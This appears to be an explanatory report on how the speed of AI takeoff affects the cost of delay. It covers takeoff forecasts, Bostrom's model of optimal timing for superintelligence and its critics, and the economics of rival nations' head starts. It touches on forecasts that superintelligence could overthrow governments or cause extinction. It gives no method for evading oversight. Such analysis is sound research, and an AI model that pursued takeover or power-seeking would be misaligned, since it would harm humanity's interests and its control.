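# How the speed of AI takeoff changes the cost of delay and the value of claiming resources early

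## What takeoff speed, delay and resource share mean

The "permanent underclass" is a popular name, in use since 2025, for the prediction that people have only a few years left to get rich before AI takes over paid work. Under this prediction, owners of capital will then buy machine labour, and everyone else will stay at whatever level of wealth they had reached. In a 2026 New York Times essay reprinted by CuencaHighLife, Jasmine Sun described the idea as class positions freezing once AI and robots can fully replace human labour. Kyle Chayka wrote in The New Yorker that the phrase was partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear, and quoted a meme account that told its readers they had two years to start a podcast and escape.

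Sun traces the older word "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans used it for factory workers whom automation had left behind. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* describes a harsher earlier sense, poor people who lived on welfare although they could work. It is unclear who first applied the word to AI. Chayka credited much of the theory to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, but according to Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, he seems never to have used the phrase "permanent underclass" in public. Most people who worry about this are not poor. *The Permanent Grind Class* places the fear among the highest earners in technology, who no longer ask how much money they need to retire.

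The serious idea behind the joke is a piece of investment advice, that people should give something up now because the same effort will gain them far less later. Governments, companies and charities face the same question as software engineers, which is when a larger share later justifies a sacrifice now.

The takeoff is the period that begins when AI greatly speeds up research or growth and ends when superintelligence and the economy it makes possible have arrived. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The transition is the period in which AI replaces human labour as the main source of income.

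### Doubling times

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. The doubling time then stays constant too. For modest rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

World output grew superexponentially, with some pauses, for most of the last two thousand years. *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses estimates assembled by the economist Brad DeLong, lists successive doubling times since the year 0 of 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Doubling times then started to lengthen. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next one took longer.

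The table gives the number of years a quantity needs to grow by various multiples if its first doubling takes one year.

| | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 26.0 |
| Each doubling takes the same time (exponential) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Each doubling takes 30% less time (superexponential) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

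An observer could hardly tell these processes apart for the first two years, but the times they take to reach the tenth doubling differ by more than two decades. In the superexponential row, the doubling times add up to no more than 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, however many doublings there are. No real process doubles forever, so some physical limit must stop the doubling before then, but a great deal of growth can fit into the last few months.

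### Speed in capability and speed in output

In this report, a fast takeoff lasts weeks to months and a slow one lasts years to decades. Other writers use different cutoffs. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, quoted by AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The more serious ambiguity is whether "takeoff" means a speedup in AI capability (what the best systems can do) or in economic output (what the world produces).

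Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for takeoff speed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected slow takeoff because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before anyone builds the real thing, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is about how much impact weaker AI systems will have had on the world before the powerful ones exist. Historical growth has mostly accelerated gradually. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over four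 times as many, and found them only before 3000 BC.

However, either speed can be fast while the other is slow. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in two parts, one that AI drives and one that it does not. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3% a year. Total output rises by about 78% over the four years to the end of year three, short of a doubling, and then more than doubles in year four. The technology has improved at the same pace throughout, yet the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's test. The opposite case is at least as plausible. Software could go from human level to superintelligence within a year, while the factories, power stations and robots that turn intelligence into goods take several years to build.

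Christiano's expectations have changed a lot since 2018. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. World output is nowhere near completing a four-year doubling, so if that forecast came true, AI capability would have taken off before economic growth had visibly begun to accelerate.

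### How long a software intelligence explosion might last

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same, with little new hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats this as the classic form of intelligence explosion. The loop is harder to sustain because researchers use up the easy ideas first and because experiments need computing power that extra researchers cannot supply.

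The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a short takeoff in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, with one year between full automation of coding and superintelligence (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). In the model behind the scenario, each doubling of the research speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before (the bottom row of the table above).

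The group's next model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), was more cautious. It measures takeoff from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It counts an AI as superintelligent when the AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. "Research taste", or skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, is central to the model. With median settings, and with better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last (top row of the table). The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Growing supplies of computing power help in all of them, so a takeoff can still reach superintelligence without an accelerating loop, but later.

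Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, used this model to estimate a 26% chance that the whole stretch takes under one year and a 43% chance that it takes under three. Lifland then raised these figures to 30% and 60% based on judgement, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Lifland is known for expecting rapid progress, but the adjusted estimate still leaves a 40% chance that the stretch takes three years or more.

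Evidence since then favours the shorter end. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by that date below 4%. They also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, which puts superintelligence about a year away if the software loop accelerates without extra hardware, which is the point in dispute.

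In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the evidence leans towards acceleration but "could still go either way", which is less certain than the toy model might suggest. Davidson splits the loop into three links and assesses the report's evidence for each. A better AI supplied much more research labour than Davidson had expected, and more effort seems to have brought somewhat more progress. The weak link is the one in between, turning labour into effective research without a matching increase in computing power. A doubled pace is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but it cannot test the milder view that scarce computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

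The technologist Ramez Naam expects no explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and asked for better data. The report weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute it, because the pace could double once and the loop could still run down later. Informed people still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the economics-minded AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. These estimates reflect views about both speed and timing, and someone could expect an explosion that comes late but happens quickly.

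### How long an industrial explosion might last

An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, and output doubles quickly because the supply of workers no longer limits it. The best-documented estimate comes from Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder started with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced human workers with robots and chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. It could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Without burning fossil fuels, it would be closer to two.

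The doubling time depends heavily on the saving rate, which is the share of income that is reinvested rather than consumed. The one-year figure applies to an economy that reinvests all its income. Binder finds that if the economy reinvested half, it would double every 20 months.

These speeds are for an economy that is already automated, unlike today's. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, overall production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. That path looks slow by Christiano's test, even though it ends in unprecedented growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* supports the slow start. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and it cannot rise far above that trend until new factories open. One component, the high-precision reducer (a type of gearbox),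 limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output.

Binder holds technology fixed at 2017 methods, which probably makes the later stages too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, because the research effort that AI systems can supply has been growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* even discusses a case for output that doubles weekly. Nobody has an input-output table for that economy, so the weekly figure deserves much less confidence than the yearly one.

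Most economists don't expect growth this fast. Binder mentions a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, but objects that it in effect assumed AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, and weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. From a base of 3% a year, a tenfold increase would mean growth of about 30% and a doubling time of about two and a half years, which is slower than Binder's figure but still far outside modern experience.

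### Delay, wealth and share

A delay can be common or relative. In a common delay, everyone reaches the transition later by the same amount. If two countries of equal size both start two years late, each still has half of their joint output, but both have to wait. In a relative delay, one actor arrives later than its rivals. When output doubles every *d* years, a lead of *L* years multiplies the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's by 2 to the power *L/d*. At today's 3% growth, a two-year lead raises that ratio by about 6%. If output doubles every year, the same lead multiplies it by four, as Binder points out, and the laggard's share of the total falls from half to a fifth. With weekly doublings, an eight-week lead would multiply the ratio by 256. The formula holds only while both sides grow at the same rate and the laggard cannot buy, copy or steal what the leader has.

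A resource share is the fraction of all wealth or usable resources that an actor controls, and it can fall while the actor's absolute wealth rises. If a family's savings grow tenfold while the world's wealth grows a hundredfold, the family can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has not risen, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by 90%. The tenfold gain matters for buying food, medicine and housing produced by robots, while the share matters for anything in fixed supply, such as land in a particular city or a say in how distant galaxies are used, because others are bidding for it too. The "permanent underclass" story confuses the two by using an argument about share to predict poverty, which is a matter of absolute wealth. Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* relies on this distinction.

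Which of these quantities matters depends on who is deciding. Humanity as a whole has no rival on Earth, so any delay is common to everyone and can do harm only through the waiting itself or through resources lost in the meantime. States and companies do have rivals. A government that slows its own AI projects may lose little if others slow too, but a great deal if they do not. Military power also depends on having more resources than the other side.

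A household has almost no influence over when the transition comes, but it can choose how much to save beforehand. That choice should depend on whether its savings will still grow, and still belong to it, after the transition. Donors also choose when to spend, but they judge the result by what the money does for other people. A donor may rationally accept having less money later, or none, if a grant made before the takeoff can change how the takeoff goes.

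## What a delay costs when everyone waits

If the whole world reaches the transition a year late, it loses anywhere from half of all future output to less than a billionth of it, depending on the assumptions.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

If output doubled every year forever, a world that started a year late would have half the output, at every later date, of one that started on time. At today's 3% growth, the late world would be only about 3% poorer. So if growth had no limit, a fast takeoff in economic output would make delay very expensive.

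Physical limits prevent exponential growth from continuing for long. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would need the sun's entire output after 44 years. Even with 3% annual growth, it would reach that point in about a thousand years. It could then spread to other stars, but no faster than light, so the volume of space within reach would grow far more slowly than anything that keeps doubling.

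Once growth stops, the delayed world catches up. The table compares two worlds in which output rises a thousandfold and then stays level for a million years. In each case, the delay holds everyone's output at today's level for the first year.

| | Output doubles every year | Output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to reach the plateau | 10 years | about 230 years |
| Output lost in the fifth year | half | 3% |
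| Output lost in any year after both worlds reach the plateau | none | none |
| Total loss, in years of present output | 999 | 999 |
| Loss as a share of the whole future | one in a million | one in a million |

The totals match because the late world passes through the same stages a year behind. By the end, it has had one year less at the plateau and one year more at the starting level, however fast the growth in between. In this example, a fast takeoff brings the plateau forward by more than two centuries, which is a real gain, but it doesn't increase the total loss from a year's delay shared by everyone. *How useful is “Progress”?* (Christiano, 2013) makes the general point that faster progress brings humanity to the same destination sooner.

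The philosopher Toby Ord turns this into a general method in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the whole future. A delay shifts the curve to the right. Ord (2024) points out in *On the value of advancing progress* that the loss depends on how the curve ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the stars burn out, a one-year delay removes a year of the curve's plateau. If humanity ends because it reaches some fatal technology, a one-year delay to all progress postpones the end too, and humanity gains a year at today's level. Nobody knows which is right, and Ord thinks this ignorance undermines the usual case for speeding everything up.

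### Astronomical losses that are tiny fractions

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ a second. That would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at a time. If each lives for a century, about 10²⁹ lives are lost for every second of delay. Under a more cautious assumption of 10 billion biological people around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

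Even so, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of even one billion years is 10 million years. For anyone who wants to maximise total well-being, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years.

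Later estimates of the yearly loss are even smaller. Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, argued that because the universe has existed for at least 10 billion years, the processes that use it up are unlikely to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. The rates at which stars burn and space expands seem to fit this.

Ord calculates his figure from the volume of space a civilisation could reach. One leaving today could reach galaxies within about 16.7 billion light years. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so leaving a year later shrinks that radius by about one light year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the fraction lost is 3 divided by 16.7 billion, or a little less than one part in 5 billion. There are several billion galaxies in that volume, so humanity loses about one galaxy for each year of delay.

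Losing a galaxy for each year of delay is an immense loss in absolute terms, but a 1% chance of extinction means losing tens of millions of galaxies on average, because extinction would forfeit all of them. The size of the future affects both losses equally, so the choice between them depends only on what fraction of the future each one takes away. If each star could support a thousand times as many people, a year's delay and a 1% risk of extinction would each mean a thousand times as many lives lost.

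| Basis for the estimate | Share of the future lost per year of delay | Delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| The million-year plateau above | one in a million | 10,000 years |
| Bostrom: galaxies last for billions of years | less than one in a billion | over 10 million years |
| Ord: distant galaxies move out of reach | about one in 5 billion | about 50 million years |
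| Christiano: the age of the universe | at most about one in 10 billion | about 100 million years |

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* makes the comparison for a decade, a more realistic delay than 10 million years. Waiting a decade might lose a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same period has an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

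By the same reasoning, the main danger of waiting is that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before superintelligence arrives. Even a one in 100,000 chance of that each year outweighs the yearly loss of galaxies at least ten-thousandfold. In Binder's simple 2021 model of this tradeoff, the best time to launch is when safety stops improving faster, in proportional terms, than other hazards accumulate. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction today, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that other hazards add 0.1% a year. Humanity should then wait about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Including the galaxies lost in the meantime doesn't noticeably change this result.

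### The case for haste on behalf of people now alive

All of this assumes that people who don't exist yet count as much as people who do. On a person-affecting view, only how things go for existing people matters, and extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom pointed out in his 2003 essay that this view favours speed, because people alive today won't benefit if humanity reaches the stars only after they have died of old age.

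*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyzes the cost of delay in detail. During a delay, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but refusing it isn't safe either.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would produce treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007, roughly). If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

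(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This gives *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

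If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to 33% with no change in quality of life, or to 67% if life becomes twice as good. So the argument depends heavily on a cure for ageing.

A launch can be postponed rather than abandoned, however, and a later launch may be safer. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it removes more risk from the launch than it adds through ordinary deaths. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting would reduce it by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would also add two percentage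 points of risk. Because the reduction and the increase are nearly equal, the best wait is only eight months.

The table shows the best wait for various assumptions, first without discounting and then with future years of life discounted at 3% a year.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none; none | none; never launch | none; never launch |
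| 1% | none; none | none; 29 years | 14 years; 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years; 2.6 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years; 1.3 years | 1.7 years; 1.7 years | 1.9 years; 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when progress is very slow, too, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur when progress is moderate, or when the initial risk is extremely high.

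Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 are worth about 18. The 97% threshold then falls to about 44%. Discounting can also favor launching sooner if life after the launch is much better than life today, because impatient people want the improvement earlier. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and life is twice as good after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 6.7.

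Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so Bostrom also counts each extra year of life as worth somewhat less than the one before. In the same case, at 3%, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Humanity would then launch with about a 21% risk that everyone dies.

The model assumes a constant risk of death, which makes short delays look much worse than they are. For people to live 40 more years on average, that risk must be 2.5% a year. But only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of about three. With a death rate of 1%, which leaves some room for ageing, the eight-month wait in the example above becomes nearly nine years, so the basic argument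 still holds but is much less urgent.

Bostrom also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. If laboratories, factories and clinical trials needed another ten years to deliver the treatments, about 600 million people would die in the meantime. A slow takeoff after the launch therefore harms people now alive in the same way as a delay before it. In the long-term calculation, by contrast, the speed of takeoff hardly mattered.

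### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

A year of safety research may be worth more at some times than at others. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns. In one illustrative schedule, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The first 16 months would cut the risk nearly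 in half. At 10% a year, the assumed rate before AGI, the same reduction would take about six years.

If AGI is five years away and launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is less than four months, given the same discounting and diminishing returns as before. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 16 months. If decision-makers could also bring AGI forward, then at an initial risk of 20% they should build it at once, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

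The case for hurrying depends on these assumed rates. If having AGI doesn't make safety research much more productive, this reason to hurry disappears. The plan also requires developers to recognise AGI when they have it and to stop there. That would be hard in a fast takeoff, when AI might advance from AGI to superintelligence within weeks unless someone deliberately delayed it.

Bostrom adds that a fixed pause is worse than a rule that responds to evidence. He models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so they can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, when nobody knows the initial risk, even these crude tests reduce the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%, although the average wait doubles to three years.

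Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into military or secret projects, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous jump when it ends. (A leader who pauses alone also loses ground to rivals, so the delay is no longer shared by everyone.) One critic replied that most of these are examples of failed pauses, and that a successful pause would halt work on chips and algorithms too. That is a fair point about an ideal pause, but governments have to choose among the pauses they can enforce.

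### Objections to the 2026 paper

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew many replies, most of which disputed its assumption that only existing people count. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. He also thought that almost any politician would consider it terrible if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive went on to live happily.

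Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position, but that it might deserve some weight in a more complicated one. He added that governments act more as if they care about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. This is evidence that people care less about the distant future than longtermists do, but not that they don't care at all, which the model requires.

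The difference matters because even a little concern for the future changes the results a lot. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, entirely selfish people would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years would still leave them about 1,008. In every case that Bostrom tabulated for this model, a 10% sacrifice allows a delay of at least four years. The recommendation to launch at once therefore depends on people being entirely selfish.

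Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the paper takes too narrow a view of what is good for existing people. He wrote that besides long and pleasant lives, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help with understanding, and that concern for ageing parents roughly balances concern for children, which favours waiting. But he conceded that he had not addressed people's wish for the world not to end, and had left it for possible future work.

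The mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* and adds one about consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, a planner who followed the model would override the wishes of the people it is meant to benefit, whereas a heart patient can refuse surgery. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. In reply to a related point from Kulveit, Bostrom said that weighing the options can inform a choice without settling who should make it. This is true, but it leaves open whether anyone may build superintelligence when many of the eight billion people it would affect object.

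A commenter raised another criticism, based on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the share of the population that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. The commenter argued that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed. Neither reply addresses the point about survivors, which falls outside a person-affecting view.

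The model's possible outcomes are long life, ordinary life and death, but a commenter called cousin_it thought a near miss could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people controlled superintelligence and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone else replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do all the work better, though that doesn't rule out cruelty for its own sake. Even a small chance of such an outcome could considerably lower the acceptable risk, because it would last as long as the extended lives that make the gamble attractive.

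The model's 97% threshold also depends on everyone receiving the treatments. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received them, average life expectancy would rise by a few hours and almost no risk would be worth taking. If one person in ten received them and everyone else kept their 40 years, the threshold would fall to 77%. If one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25%.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to avoid dying. Several commenters mentioned ordinary biotechnology, more limited AI for medical research, and cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom accepts that progress in any of these would justify waiting longer, though very few people sign up for cryonics. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 20%, if medicine lowered everyone's death rate to that of a 20-year-old as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause would lengthen from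 under four months to 16 months. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough unlikely to come quickly without superintelligence, but gives no probability.

### Values that make common delay expensive

If all future people count equally, a delay of years or decades that everyone shares loses almost nothing in itself, and almost any improvement in safety justifies it. The loss becomes large for those who care mainly about people now alive and expect superintelligence to cure ageing for nearly everyone. Giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Believing that a life is more or less complete at about 70 weakens that case, although Bostrom suspects that this belief comes more from the miseries of old age than from any real limit on the value of living.

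People who care only about themselves will still disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk of launching falls by a tenth each year. Under the rule behind Bostrom's waiting times, someone with a 5% chance of dying in the coming year, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should want to launch if the risk is below about 32%. A 40-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying should want to keep waiting if the risk is above about 1%, at least until age raises their chance of dying.

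## What a delay costs when rivals keep going

Humanity loses almost nothing on a cosmic scale if everyone delays by a year. But if only one country or company waits, its rivals keep growing during that year, and its loss depends on how fast they grow and whether it ever catches up.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose that two countries have equal output, *Y*₀, and that each grows at a constant rate *g* from the day it automates its economy. The leader automates *L* years before the laggard. When the laggard has been growing for *t* years, the leader has been growing for *t* + *L* years, so the ratio of their outputs is

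*Y*₀e^(*g*(*t* + *L*)) / *Y*₀e^(*gt*) = e^(*gL*).

The *t* cancels out, so the leader's output stays the same multiple of the laggard's however long growth continues. The table shows the leader's share of their combined output.

| Lead | Output grows 3% a year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three months | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50.1% | 51.4% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
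| 6 months | 50.4% | 58.6% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 1 year | 50.7% | 66.7% | 94.1% | 99.98% |

A country that was level with its rival and then paused alone for six months would have 49.6% of their combined output at today's growth rate, 41.4% if output doubled every year, and 1.5% if it doubled every month. It would still reach every level of output that its rival had reached, but six months later.

A country that is ahead can pause for a while without losing much. With monthly doublings, a leader with a one-year lead could pause for six months and see its share slip from 99.98% to 98.5%. If it paused for another six months, its share would fall to half. Losing the last few months of a lead reduces the leader's share far more than losing the first few, so a government that overestimated its lead by half a year could lose about half its share during a pause it thought was safe.

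### When the bigger economy also grows faster

In these examples the gap opens during the head start and then stays the same. Tom Davidson considers a gap that keeps widening in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can invest its output in more labour, which produces more output to invest. Davidson expects growth to accelerate as a result, and models each country's output as

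*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is a constant. An economy on this path grows at a rate of *k* times its current size, so the larger of two economies always grows faster. Take *k* = 0.01 and starting sizes of 8 and 1, which is roughly the ratio of the American economy to the British one. The larger economy starts out growing at 8% a year and the smaller one at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
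|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 1.06 | 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 12.5 years, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. But by year 12 the larger economy already produces more than 99% of total output.

An economy's lead in size can also be measured in years. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind, but the gap in size widens even if neither pauses. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, or a 128-fold difference in output.

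### Trade and missing industries

This model assumes that each country grows using only its own output, but countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country gained the technology at once and the rest of the world traded freely, the rest would outgrow the US. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else.

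Davidson thinks the country leading in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised the ratio of American output to everyone else's by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US would produce about 73% of the total. China, starting from 1:4, would produce two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and still ended up far short of half. An alliance would need less growth, since by Davidson's figures the US, the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% of world output together, although they would drop below half if even Australia left.

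No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialist firms in many countries, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's output, and it would recover quickly if growth were fast. Output would have to double about 1.6 times to return to its old level, which takes 37 years at 3% annual growth, 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it in order to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

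Davidson is therefore unconvinced by this objection. But his reply assumes that growth resumes at full speed straight after the break. A country that could no longer make advanced chips would lose growth as well as output until it had rebuilt that industry.

### Copying the leader

Davidson worries much more about technological diffusion. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China to grow much faster than the US for long periods. AI spreads the same way. Davidson thinks that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 reasoning model, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American techniques for its R1 model. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

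For a country to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid its companies to make many profitable sales abroad. This would leave the country poorer than it could have been, but with a larger share of world output. Without a ban, the companies would have strong reasons to sell. AI supplies mental labour, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human physical labour, and most of those are outside the US. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches German workers to make robots in German factories. Those robots build the next generation of robots in Germany, where the government can tax the proceeds. If several American companies compete to supply the AI, the German factory owners may keep most of the profit, but a single American supplier could take most of it.

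The benefit of copying depends on how long it takes. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones. At 3% growth, a country that is always six years behind has about 16% less output than the leader. If output doubles every year, it has one sixty-fourth of the leader's output.

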